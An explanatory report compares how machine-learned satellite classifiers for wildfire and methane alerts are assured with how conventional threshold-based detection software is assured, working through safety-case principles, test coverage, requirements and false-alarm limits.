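# Assuring machine-learned satellite classifiers that raise alerts for critical infrastructure, compared with conventional software

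## What these alerting systems do and what it means to assure them

Several public and commercial services search satellite images for wildfires, gas leaks and other dangers, and warn the people who can act. Each relies on a remote-sensing classifier, which is software that detects whether something, such as a fire, is present in a satellite or airborne image and where. In some newer services, this classifier is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on example images. Assuring such a system means establishing justified confidence that it is safe enough for a stated use.

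Critical infrastructure means the installations and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as power lines, pipelines, dams and railways. Some satellite alerts warn of an outside threat to it, such as a fire burning towards a power line. These usually go to a fire service, and Greece's national fire service is one user. Others report that the infrastructure itself is failing, because gas is escaping from a well or the ground is moving under a dam or a railway embankment. These go to the owner or to a government. In 2025 the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), run by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), notified governments and companies of 3,738 methane plumes from the oil and gas sector, according to *Observation-conditioned probability of detection for satellite methane point sources* (Montesino-SanMartin, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2026).

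### One alert, from image to response

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues at the University of York and the Glasgow space company Craft Prospect describe a wildfire alert system in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023). In their design, eight CubeSats (small satellites built to a standard size) circle the Earth about every 94 minutes at an altitude of 450 kilometres. Over the region of interest, the US state of Oregon, each satellite processes a new image every five seconds. Each image, or scene, covers 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. Onboard software cuts it into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, and a neural network marks the pixels that show fire.

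If the network detects a fire, the satellite sends a short text message with the fire's location and the time of detection to a ground station, ahead of all other data. The station is at the far end of the region in the satellite's direction of travel, which keeps the delay between detection and transmission short. From there the alert goes to the fire service, which chooses a response based on how many fires are in its area, how they are spread out and how far they are from its base.

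The Greek chain is similar. OroraTech, the Munich company that developed the system with Greece, describes four satellites, a ground station in the country, and a data feed that reaches the fire services through the Ministry of Digital Governance. Fire officers also use each fire's radiative power, a measure of the heat it gives off. Colonel Zisoula Ntasiou of the Greek fire service told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that with ten fires burning across the country, the service would prioritize those with higher power. The satellite data therefore influence which fires must wait for crews.

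A methane notice goes through a slower process. Models flag a possible plume in the satellite data, an analyst checks it, and MARS then notifies the government and the company concerned, which has to find and repair the leak.

### Two ways to build the detector

The older kind of detector is a threshold algorithm, a conventional program in which people wrote the rules and numerical limits. Fires radiate strongly in the mid-wave infrared (about 3 to 4 micrometres). *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the established programs compare each pixel with the ground around it and flag those that stand out. Further rules then reject common false alarms, such as sunglint (sunlight reflected off a surface) and hot bare ground. NASA's *Fire Information for Resource Management System* (FIRMS) distributes detections from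 the MODIS and VIIRS instruments, whose standard fire programs work this way, and anyone can subscribe to its email alerts. An engineer who doubts one of these detections can read the program and find the rule that produced it.

A learned classifier has no such list of rules. A neural network is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The developers first collect images and attach a label to each: the answer that training will take as true. For fire detection the label is usually a map of the burning pixels. The network processes a tile and gives every pixel a score *p* between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimated probability of fire. A formula called the loss then measures how far the score lies from the label *y*, which is 1 for fire and 0 for no fire. Both the York team and OroraTech used a common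 one, binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

With natural logarithms, a burning pixel that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the total loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of tiles. It repeats this many times. The York team added a second term to the loss to measure how well the predicted fire area overlaps the labelled one.

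OroraTech had 839 annotated scenes, recorded between August 2023 and August 2025, each with at least one confirmed fire. It used 589 for training, 126 for choosing settings and 124 for the final test. One of those settings is the cutoff score above which a pixel counts as fire. A learned classifier therefore still contains a threshold, but it applies to a score computed with the learned weights rather than to a quantity measured by the instrument, as in a written rule.

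### Why operators turn to learned classifiers

Much of the pressure on these systems is to deliver alerts quickly. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a FIRMS alert arrives about 51 hours after a fire starts, with up to two days until a satellite passes over and three hours for processing and delivery. NASA now delivers detections for the United States and Canada in real time, so in Oregon the wait for the next pass is the larger problem. Adding satellites shortens that wait regardless of the software they carry.

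The radio link is a second bottleneck. The York team assumed a 10 Mbit/s link, images of 20.4 MB and text alerts of 5 kB. An image then takes about 16 seconds to send, so a ground station can receive about 30 during an eight-minute pass. A picture of a fire could wait in the queue for the full eight minutes, or until a later pass if the backlog is long. Thirty text alerts take 0.12 seconds to send, which leaves the rest of the pass for fuller images of the affected areas that people on the ground can use to check the alerts.

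Saving bandwidth is a good reason to detect fires on board, but any detector that fits on the satellite would save the same amount, including a threshold algorithm. The case for a neural network in particular depends on the measurements the detector has to work with. According to Rötzer and colleagues, who work at OroraTech, the established threshold programs rely on calibrated readings in several wavelength bands and need tuning for each sensor. The company skips calibration to save time and gives its network raw readings from a single band, in which a young fire may fill one pixel or less. Most versions of the trained network take up about a megabyte or less, small enough for an on-board computer running at 10 watts. OroraTech aims to raise an alert within ten minutes of the satellite passing over.

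Operators also hope for fewer false alarms. Thermal sensors pick up solar panels, hot factory roofs and sunbaked rock, and officials in the Greek programme told the Associated Press that the AI models filter these out before alerts reach the emergency services. However, OroraTech reports that sunglint remains a persistent source of error for its network, because a bright reflection can look like a weak fire in a single uncalibrated band. The company also compared the network with the VIIRS fire product on a scene that both instruments recorded within ten minutes of each other. Both found 103 clusters of fire, VIIRS alone found another 33, and the network alone found 3. This comparison cannot rank the two methods, because it covers only one scene and the instruments differ too much. It suggests that the network's advantage is speed more than sensitivity, since several of the fires it left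 out showed only weak heat signals.

Methane monitoring uses machine learning mainly because of the volume of data. MARS draws on more than 30 satellite instruments and has analysed over 1.3 million observations since 2023. According to UNEP figures in UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets UNEP's analysts process 12 to 15 times more data than before.

### What was in service in late 2026

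MARS is the most established of these systems. It became fully operational in 2024 and, according to UNEP, has since contributed to more than 40 actions to cut emissions. OroraTech's network was running on nine of the company's satellites by May 2026.

It is less clear whether the Greek system is operational. Greece launched its four satellites in May 2026, becoming the first country to build a dedicated constellation into its national firefighting system, as Gatopoulos (2026) reported in *Suitcase-sized satellites are scanning for Greek wildfires in a global first*. The international fire service association CTIF announced that alerts had begun, in *Greece deploys world‑first wildfire‑detection satellites as AI system begins sending real‑time alerts*. But when the European Space Agency published the system's first image on 7 July, in *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026), it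 still referred to "future operational services".

FireSat is the most ambitious project. The nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance leads it, and the Californian company Muon Space builds the satellites. The first three operational satellites went into orbit on 7 July 2026, after a prototype in March 2025. According to the launch statement, reprinted by HeliOps, testing would take about three months, and a first group of fire agencies and scientists would receive data at least twice a day in the last quarter of 2026. In September, Earth Fire Alliance (2026) released the first pictures of active fires. One showed a single hotspot in the Porto district of Portugal, which partners in the country confirmed as the last stage of a small wildfire. The alliance says the smallest detectable fire is 5 by 5 metres. That figure describes the sensor, not how often the system misses fires or raises false alarms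 in daily use. The alliance introduced its calibration and validation campaign only on 22 October (Earth Fire Alliance, *Newsroom*).

The role of machine learning in FireSat was also not yet settled. Google Research's *FireSat* describes a plan to compare each new image with the previous thousand images of the same spot, allow for local weather, and then decide whether a fire is present. In September 2026 the company was still "exploring" how to use AI for this, according to *Ask a Scientist* (Lanquist, 2026). The first users are nevertheless preparing for the data. The Oregon State Fire Marshal intends to put it on the shared map that its incident commanders use, and the Texas A&M Forest Service wants it mainly to improve its models of how fires spread, according to StateScoop's *As wildfire satellites enter orbit, early adopter states prepare for new data*. An error would matter sooner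 on the commanders' map than in the fire-spread models.

A full constellation of more than 50 satellites would pass over every place on Earth every 20 minutes. The Office of the Governor of California gives the date as 2030 (*California's wildfire defense blasts off*, 2026), while the alliance's target is the early 2030s.

### Misses, false alarms and the safety case

A detector can miss a real event or raise a false alarm by reporting an event that is not there. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two. In OroraTech's training images, fire fills about one usable pixel in 5,500, so a detector that never reported anything would classify about 99.98% of pixels correctly and miss every fire. An operator who lowers the cutoff score gets fewer misses but more false alarms, because the network reports more of the faint fires and more of the hot roofs.

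Both kinds of error in a fire alert can endanger people within hours. A missed fire or an alert with the wrong location delays the response, so crews face a larger and less controlled fire. A false alarm can send crews to a place with no fire while a real one burns elsewhere. The York team treats these as the system's two hazards and sets numerical limits on each. The fire service also receives reports from the ground, which may correct either error.

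Errors in methane notices do their harm more slowly. Methane warms the climate about 80 times as strongly as carbon dioxide over 20 years, so a missed leak does harm for as long as it continues, but a delay of a few hours changes little. A false notice would lead a company to make an unnecessary inspection and make it less likely to act on the next notice, though the analyst's check makes false notices rarer. MARS also keeps the satellite passes in which it found no plume, because these can support a company's report that it has fixed a leak. Montesino-SanMartin and colleagues point out that strong wind, image noise or a less sensitive instrument can also produce an image with no visible plume. A miss at that stage could therefore be taken as proof that a repair worked when it had not.

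People who rely on a detector need reason to believe that these errors are rare enough. A safety case gives them that reason in a form other people can examine. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It divides a broad claim, such as that the detector is safe enough to alert the fire service in Oregon, into narrower claims about the requirements, the data and the tests, until each rests on a document or a test result. The claim applies only to a stated range of places, seasons, sensors and conditions, which engineers call the operating domain. Evidence from within this domain does not support using the detector outside it. The York team's domain, for example, excludes deserts, the sea and night-time.

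The York safety case covers only the neural network. The satellite, the ground station, the communication links and the fire service's response belong to a wider safety case for the whole system, which the team did not publish with this one. When the paper appeared in 2023, the network had not yet flown, but the team had run it in a simulation of the satellite's hardware, using real Landsat-8 images of Oregon.

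## How conventional software is assured, and which steps fail for a learned classifier

Engineers have long written safety cases for the software in aircraft, trains and nuclear power stations, and each industry has its own standards for this work. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) argues that the same few principles underlie all of these standards. It lists four, plus one that governs how much evidence the others need, and calls them the "4+1" principles. They do not refer to program code, so they also apply to a learned classifier, but the usual evidence for them depends on code that people have written and can read.

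### The "4+1" principles and their usual evidence

**The first principle is that requirements must address the ways the software could contribute to a hazard.** Engineers start with the whole system and work out how it could harm someone, for example with a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes. They then write a requirement for each contribution the software could make, and each requirement has to name the failure. For example, some infusion pumps registered one keypress as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100, and a general requirement for correct software would not have led engineers to that fault.

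**Principle 2: the detailed requirements must keep the intent of the original ones.** In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landing at Warsaw in heavy rain failed to slow down in time and hit an embankment, killing two people. A sound safety requirement allowed the spoilers and thrust reversers to work only on the ground. The detailed design defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down tilted to one side and its wheels slid on the water, so neither condition held. The software followed its specification and kept both systems off.

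The usual evidence here is a set of traceability records, which link each requirement to more detailed ones and finally to lines of code. Design reviewers then check that each link preserves the requirement's purpose. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly find that the standards are good at requiring these links but weaker at requiring developers to justify them.

**Principle 3: the software must satisfy its requirements.** Testing supplies most of the evidence. Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run, and branch coverage requires the tests to take every decision both ways. For the most critical software, engineers may also prove mathematically that it satisfies its requirements.

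**Principle 4: developers must find and control hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.** On a Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005, the pilots received false warnings and the autopilot made dangerous movements. One of the plane's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But restarting the sensor unit erased the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the broken accelerometer. Engineers look for such behaviour by analysing how the design could fail. They also use static analysis, in which a tool checks the code for errors, such as a possible division by zero, without running it.

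**Principle 4+1** requires confidence in software to be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one. Because the two fail independently, the software needs less evidence than it would if used alone. The analyst who checks each methane plume for MARS also reduces the evidence the model needs, but by less than at Sizewell, because an analyst looking at the same ambiguous image may make the same mistake as the model.

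### A requirement traced to a line of a threshold rule

The fire-detection rule in *Active fire detection using Landsat-8/OLI data* (Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this evidence. The rule uses images from Landsat-8, a US satellite, with 30-metre pixels. By day, it uses reflectance (ρ), the fraction of sunlight that a surface appears to reflect in each channel. Fire raises the reading in channel 7 (short-wave infrared) but has little effect on channel 5 (near infrared). Over ground that isn't burning, the two channels rise and fall together. A pixel much brighter in channel 7 than in channel 5 therefore probably contains fire.

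A pixel can qualify by any of three routes:

- **Intense fire:** ρ7/ρ5 > 2.5, and ρ7 − ρ5 > 0.3, and ρ7 > 0.5.
- **Overloaded sensor:** ρ6 > 0.8, and ρ1 < 0.2, and either ρ5 > 0.4 or ρ7 < 0.1.
- **Fainter fire:** ρ7/ρ5 > 1.8 and ρ7 − ρ5 > 0.17. The pixel must then stand out from the valid background pixels in a 61 × 61 window around it. Its ρ7/ρ5 must exceed their mean by three standard deviations or 0.8, whichever is larger, and its ρ7 must exceed their mean by three standard deviations or 0.08. Finally, ρ7/ρ6 must exceed 1.6.

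Tracing a requirement to the overloaded-sensor route shows why it accepts pixels that are dark in the channel that fire brightens. In the wildfire safety case, Hawkins and colleagues require the service to identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in its area. They note that their system requirements would be the same for a detector without machine learning, so this requirement can also apply to Schroeder's rule.

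A very hot fire can drive channel 7 so far beyond its range that the stored number wraps round to a low value. An image of California's Rim fire, taken on 31 August 2013, shows a ring of high channel 7 readings around a core where they fall close to zero. The intense-fire route would reject that core because it requires a ρ7 above 0.5. The general requirement to find fires therefore implies a more specific one, to recognise fire where channel 7 has overloaded, which the overloaded-sensor route meets. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and back, and can say what would go wrong if someone deleted the line.

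Testing the branches is equally direct. The table lists seven hypothetical pixels, all with ρ1 = 0.1. Unless a row gives other values, the background has a mean ρ7/ρ5 of 0.8 (standard deviation 0.1) and a mean ρ7 of 0.15 (standard deviation 0.03).

| Hypothetical pixel | ρ5 | ρ6 | ρ7 | What decides the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense fire | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | ρ7/ρ5 is 3.0 and ρ7 is high | Fire |
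| Overloaded core | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Channels 1, 5 and 6 fit an overload | Fire |
| Faint fire | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | Passes every fainter-fire condition | Fire |
| Vegetation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | ρ7/ρ5 is only 0.5 | No fire |
| Faint fire, background ρ7/ρ5 averages 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | ρ7/ρ5 is 2.1, limit 2.3 | No fire |
| Faint fire, background ρ7 averages 0.25 (standard deviation 0.07) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | ρ7 is below the limit of 0.46 | No fire |
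| Faint fire with a brighter channel 6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 | ρ7/ρ6 is 1.4, limit 1.6 | No fire |

Together these pixels cover both outcomes of each of the six main decisions in the daytime rule. The complete program would need more tests for its water mask, night-time rule and comparison with earlier images.

Aviation's strictest coverage criterion goes further by requiring tests that show each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the intense-fire route, one condition cannot. If ρ7 is more than 2.5 times ρ5, then ρ5 is less than 0.4ρ7, and the difference between them is more than 0.6ρ7. With ρ7 above 0.5, that difference always exceeds 0.3, so the condition ρ7 − ρ5 > 0.3 is redundant. The redundancy is harmless, but it shows that when code is readable, an engineer can use a few lines of algebra to prove something about it for every possible pixel. Static analysis would raise the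 more practical question of what the program does when it has to divide by ρ5 or ρ6 and that value is zero.

Design review can also find hazards from the program's description alone, before anything has gone wrong. After the daytime tests, the program compares its detections with images from the previous 176 days. If it detected fire in the same pixel before, it labels the new detection a "persistent source", on the assumption that vegetation in a 30-metre square burns out within a few days. In a scene of Iraqi oil fields, this comparison reclassified 1,289 of 1,400 detections, including all the gas flares. That helps with mapping vegetation fires, but a dangerous fire in the same pixels as a flare would get the same label, and an alert service that discarded persistent sources would miss it.

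### The same steps for a U-Net

A U-Net is a neural network that marks regions in an image. Its first half condenses the image into a coarse summary, its second half expands the summary back to full size, and direct links between the halves restore fine detail. Kovaleski, Premebida and Paulo (2026), in *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery*, trained one on Landsat-8 images cut into tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. With the best choice of channels, it reached an F1 score above 92% on two of three test sets. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of reported fire pixels that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real fire pixels that the network reports:

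F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The network can perform well, but it is hard to support a safety claim with anything other than scores of this kind. Hawkins and colleagues argue that established methods fit machine learning badly because those methods assume that developers break requirements down until they reach the implementation, that people can understand the resulting software, and that coverage figures show when testing is sufficient.

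Principle 1 applies unchanged to a learned classifier. Engineers identify hazards while treating the software as a black box, and a missed fire delays the response whether the program was learned or written by hand.

Preserving the intent of the requirements is harder. A U-Net applies the same code to every image and its behaviour depends on its weights, so no line of the code deals with overloaded sensors. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training examples take the place of a written functional specification for a learned component, and that these examples are always an incomplete specification. An engineer could require the training images to include overloaded cores with correct labels, but that would not guarantee that the network had learned the right response.

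In the Coimbra experiment, Kovaleski and colleagues trained one version of the network only on tiles whose largest connected fire covered at most 16 pixels, then tested it on tiles with larger fires. The Rim fire image had more than 4,500 burning pixels, so the training tiles can have contained few, if any, wildfire cores of that intensity. The F1 score on the larger fires still exceeded 92%, which is encouraging, but an average over pixels does not show whether the network finds overloaded cores. Checking that would require collecting such cores and testing the network on them separately. The requirement would then trace directly to a test result, with no design step in between for a reviewer to examine.

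Reviewers can examine the network's architecture, but they learn little from it about what the network will do. Kovaleski and colleagues trained two other architectures on the same data, and one of them, DeepLabV3+, missed a large share of the fire pixels. They suggest that its heavier reliance on context may be the cause, but they found the weakness only by running the experiment. They also trained every network five times from different random starting points and reported the average. Those averages describe the training method, but a safety case has to cover the one set of weights that goes into service.

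Branch testing is trivial for a U-Net, because it performs essentially the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every tile. A single picture runs nearly all of its code, whether or not the picture contains a fire. Static analysis still works on the program that runs the network and can show, for example, that it never reads outside its memory. But the dangerous mistakes are more likely to be in the weights. The National Academies report describes a classifier meant to distinguish bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Principle 4 is meant to catch this kind of unforeseen behaviour, which no one could have found by checking the code for errors.

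Diagnosis and repair also differ. Schroeder's night-time rule reports a fire when the channel 7 radiance exceeds 1 watt per square metre per steradian per micrometre. It missed one gas site in North Dakota because the reading there was 0.55. Developers can tell in advance that lowering the limit to 0.5 would change the result only for pixels with readings between 0.5 and 1. They usually repair a network by adding examples like the ones it got wrong and retraining it. Retraining can change weights throughout the network and therefore its answer for any image, so they have to repeat tests that it passed before.

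These losses also affect how evidence can scale with risk. For conventional software, engineers can respond to a higher risk with new kinds of evidence, such as stricter coverage, line-by-line review or proof. Most of these add little for a large network. The National Academies report concludes that verification has to fall back on testing, and recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data. When the risk is higher, engineers can therefore mostly just use more test images and choose them more independently.

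### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have tried to restore a measure of coverage by looking inside the network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen cutoff. The measure is then:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test image / all neurons

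Neuron coverage distinguishes between test sets, which code coverage hardly does for a network, but a neuron has no known connection to a requirement. When tests leave a branch of Schroeder's rule unused, an engineer can read the branch, work out which pixels would reach it, and either test one or delete the branch. An inactive neuron gives no such guidance, since it may respond to a rare kind of fire or to nothing important. Activating every neuron once also does not show that the tests have explored how neurons act together. In principle, two images could achieve 100% coverage if each activated the half that the other left inactive.

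Experiments on neuron coverage have also been discouraging. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test images designed to raise it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* As coverage rose, the tests exposed fewer defects, the images looked less natural, and the networks' answers became more skewed towards particular classes. High neuron coverage therefore gives a buyer little reason for confidence. Code coverage does not prove that tests are good either, but its gaps raise specific, answerable questions.

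### Does the difficulty come from the task or from learning?

This comparison arguably favours the threshold rule too much, because the rule's limits also came from data. Schroeder and colleagues set them by studying how readings were distributed in sample scenes, which they call training data, with help from analysts who had classified the pixels. A Brazilian master's thesis, *Detecção de fogo ativo por aprendizado profundo em imagens provenientes do satélite* (Fusioka, 2021), likewise describes the standard Landsat-8 rules as adjusted to find the best parameters for the sensor. An engineer can trace the overloaded-sensor route to a fault in the instrument, but the limit for a fainter fire is 1.8 rather than 1.7 because 1.8 worked on the sample, not because of any safety requirement.

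The rule also lacks a complete specification to conform to. The National Academies report raises the problem of formally specifying that an image contains a car, and fire presents the same problem. Schroeder and colleagues often saw pixels of intermediate brightness beside burning ones, probably because image processing smears the signal. They classed these pixels as free of fire and did not count them as misses. This convention is reasonable, but other experts could draw the boundary elsewhere. The same limitation affects the table of hypothetical pixels, where two of the "no fire" results concern a faint fire against a difficult background. A branch test would pass in both cases because the program followed the rule, even though it missed the fire.

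A readable rule does not guarantee few errors either. Across 13 daytime scenes, about 0.2% of the pixels that Schroeder's program reported as fire were false alarms. About 60% of the reported pixels came from two scenes, one of large wildfires in South Africa and one of mostly agricultural fires in northern India. In an industrial part of eastern China, 26 detections remained after the comparison with earlier images, and nine of them coincided with factories and other urban structures, a false alarm rate of 34.6%. The rate was 16.1% in an Indonesian scene, and the program could have had this many false alarms in China and Indonesia even if every branch worked perfectly.

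Networks have even outperformed such rules. Pereira, Fusioka and colleagues (2021), in *Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery*, trained networks to imitate three published rules, including Schroeder's, and compared the results with fires that a person had marked. The best network achieved 87.2% precision and 92.4% recall. Fusioka reports that the networks beat the original rules in the great majority of these comparisons. In a scene of Milan, however, all the rules and all the networks raised false alarms, so replacing one technique with the other would not have solved that problem.

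Some difficulties come from the task and would remain if a person had written the detector. Fire has no exact definition, and a hot roof resembles a small fire in the available channels. Whether the detector is hand-written or learned, its developers must estimate its errors from labelled scenes of the places where it will operate.

The National Academies report makes a common comparison between an error rate of 5%, an excellent result on a standard image-recognition test, and the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that current standards enable for critical subsystems. The first figure is the share of photographs classified wrongly, while the second is the rate of dangerous failures, normally per hour of operation, so they measure different things. A threshold rule that confuses factories with fires also errs far more often than once in a billion. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on any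 image classifier alone where the risk is severe, but it is little help in deciding whether a person or a training program should set the limits.

Other difficulties do come from learning. Schroeder's rule has about 20 adjustable numbers and takes the surroundings into account only through averages and standard deviations, so it cannot rely on incidental details of the background. A network with up to millions of weights can use any pattern in the tile that happened to accompany fire in the training images, including patterns that are absent elsewhere. Its developers therefore have to look for a much wider range of possible mistakes, which they cannot list by reading the program.

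Learned classifiers are also weak on rare cases. Training usually minimises the average error, and the National Academies report warns that this favours common situations over unusual ones. Overloaded pixels are rare, so a network could misclassify them with almost no effect on its average error. Schroeder and colleagues understood the sensor and wrote a rule for these pixels despite their rarity. Developers of a network can give such cases extra weight in training, but they must first know that the cases exist and then test whether the extra weight was enough.

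The defender's argument therefore holds for much of Principle 3. Both kinds of detector need testing against real scenes, and a buyer who demands statistical evidence for a network should demand it for a threshold rule too. The argument is less convincing for Principles 2 and 4, because engineers can use readable rules to explain design choices and discover some hazards in advance. A learned classifier may still be safer if it misses fewer fires, but its safety case has to include a broader search for unexpected failures to make up for the lack of readable rules to review.

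### Cheaper proofs about conventional code

Formal proof used to take too much work for most conventional software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI has sharply reduced that work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem.

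A security property, such as freedom from memory errors, is narrower than correct calculation, but Schroeder's daytime rule is short and precise enough that both could plausibly be proved for a program that implements it. A proof of correct calculation could replace the seven test pixels with a guarantee that the program follows the written rule for every pixel. In this respect, easier proofs widen the gap between conventional software and learned classifiers, because nobody has a comparable written rule for what a U-Net's weights should do. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of neural networks, such as stability under small changes to an image, but the methods do not yet scale to large networks.

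Much of the software around a network is conventional, so the gap does not widen for the whole alert system. Conventional code cuts the scene into tiles, converts pixel positions into coordinates and composes the message to the ground station. A mistake in the coordinates could send a crew to the wrong valley even if the network marked the fire correctly. Developers of learned detectors can use the cheaper proofs for these parts, and buyers now have more reason to ask for them.

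A formal proof that a program detects fires relies on a model of the real world, and Hawkins, Habli and Kelly cautioned in 2013 that it is hard to show that such a model matches reality. The overloaded sensor is an example. Suppose an engineer had assumed that a hotter fire always gives a higher reading in channel 7, and had used this to prove that the intense-fire route catches the hottest fires. The proof could have been flawless, and the program would still have missed the core of the Rim fire. Schroeder and colleagues discovered the problem by looking at images of real fires.

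## Setting safety requirements for the alert

Safety requirements turn the ways a system could cause harm into limits that engineers can check. For the Oregon wildfire alert, Hawkins and colleagues started from two hazards: the fire service misses an emergency, or an alert sends it to a false one. They set three requirements to address the first hazard and one to address the second, then translated three of the four into requirements for the neural network.

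| Whole alert system | Classifier |
|---|---|
| Locate an active wildfire within 200 m of its true position | Mark no pixel as fire that is 6 pixels or more outside the real fire's boundary |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures in the area | Identify 95% of the real fires that satisfy Schroeder's conditions |
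| Raise false alarms no more often than the current service, which averages 52 a month | Report fire in scenes that contain none no more than 52 times a month |

The classifier must also meet its limits in every kind of terrain, cloud cover and season within its operating domain.

The four requirements in the left-hand column don't mention machine learning, so they would also apply to a threshold algorithm, and a buyer can write them before choosing a technique. The classifier's safety case explicitly assumes that the wider safety assessment identified the right requirements, so an error in one of these numbers would pass straight through to the network.

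### From the system to pixels and scenes

Meeting the three-hour limit depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly its message arrives, so the team allocated none of that time to the classifier. The classifier can still delay an alert, because if the network misses a fire on one pass and finds it on the next, the fire service loses the time in between. The operating domain also excludes night, so the network cannot be relied on to report a fire that starts at dusk within three hours. Either another source has to cover those hours or the requirement needs an exception. The project's guidance, the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, limits the requirements to "visible" fires, which presumably leaves out fires under thick cloud. The fire service would need to know this.

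The 200-metre limit on location error has to cover every source of error. Six pixels of 30 metres each take up 180 metres, which leaves 20 metres for everything else, including error in the satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing. From an altitude of 450 kilometres, an error of about 0.0025 degrees in that estimate would use up all 20 metres. However, the 30-metre pixels belong to Landsat-8, which supplied the training images, while the planned camera can resolve 10 metres. At that resolution, six pixels cover only 60 metres, which leaves 140 metres for the rest of the system. Because pixel size depends on the sensor, a limit in pixels should always be given with the distance in metres.

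The pixel limit also restricts only what the network marks outside a fire, so a network that marked one corner of a long fire front would satisfy it. But the limit allows no exceptions, so marking a single hot roof breaks the location requirement if the scene contains a real fire ten kilometres away. Oddly, the same mistake in a scene without fires would instead count as one of the 52 allowed each month.

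To set a requirement for misses, the team had to define what counts as a fire. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) suggests partially specifying concepts that have no complete definition. The York team did something similar by borrowing Schroeder's threshold rule. Testers can apply that definition to any image, but it is narrower than the system requirement, which also covers active wildfires too faint for the rule, such as smouldering ones. Suppose the rule recognises 80% of the wildfires in the images, and the network finds 95% of those but none of the others. The classifier would meet its requirement, but the system would fail its own because it would find only 76% of the wildfires.

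### What training adds to the problem

The problems described so far would also affect a threshold algorithm. With a learned classifier, developers must also express the requirements as labels and as a loss that training can reduce. The York team's loss, which combines cross-entropy with a measure of overlap, includes neither a distance in metres nor a monthly count. A pixel wrongly marked as fire adds the same amount to the cross-entropy, for a given score, whether it is beside a real fire or ten kilometres away, although only the distant one would send a crew to the wrong place.

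Pixel scores can also hide missed fires. If one of 20 fires covers 1,000 pixels and the others cover four each, a network that finds only the large one has found 93% of the burning pixels but only 5% of the fires. Testing a threshold algorithm this way has the same problem, but a network is also trained on the pixel score. Shahbeigi and Hawkins caution that even a correctly calculated recall does not directly show whether operation is safe, because the harm from a miss depends on the circumstances. Developers therefore have to check the safety requirement with a different measure from the one they use for training.

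### Three readings of the false-alarm limit

The figure of 52 comes from NASA's FIRMS. Hawkins and colleagues report that FIRMS detects around 5,000 wildfires in the United States in an average month, and that about 52 of these detections are false. They use the national figures to indicate the performance needed in Oregon, and apply the whole national count to that one state.

The limit could instead be a proportion, about 1% of alerts, or it could be Oregon's share, by land area, of the national count of 52 false alarms a month. Oregon has about 249,000 square kilometres of land, 2.7% of the US total, so its share would be 1.4 false alarms a month, or 17 a year. The table shows how many false alarms each reading would allow in a quiet month, a busy month and a month in which Oregon had as many alerts as the whole country normally has.

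| Alerts in Oregon in a month | Count: false alarms allowed | Proportion: false alarms allowed | Land area: false alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 (52% of alerts) | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 52 (1.0%) | 52 | 1.4 |

The count and the proportion agree only in the last row. In a quiet month, the count would allow more than half of all alerts to be false. It also allows about 37 times as many false alarms per square kilometre as FIRMS produces nationally, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to be no worse than the current service.

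Land area is a crude guide, because fires and hot surfaces are not spread evenly. The number of detections might be a better one. Lin, McCarty and colleagues (2014), in *Management and climate contributions to satellite-derived active fire trends*, counted the detections made between 2001 and 2010 by one of the satellites that supply FIRMS. The Pacific region had 4,323 a year out of 25,707 in the contiguous United States, or 17%. If false alarms followed the same pattern, the region's share of the 52 would be about nine a month, and Oregon, which is only part of the region, would have fewer.

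How the false-alarm limit is read affects how accurate the network has to be on each image. If the satellites covered Oregon once a day without overlap, they would take about 390 scenes a day, or 11,700 a month. A limit of 52 would then allow a false alarm in one scene out of 225, while the land-area reading would allow one in about 8,300. The reading can also change whether a detector passes. Under the middle of three ways of judging York's simulated passes, 27 detections were false, which is within the limit as a count but is 2.9% of all detections.

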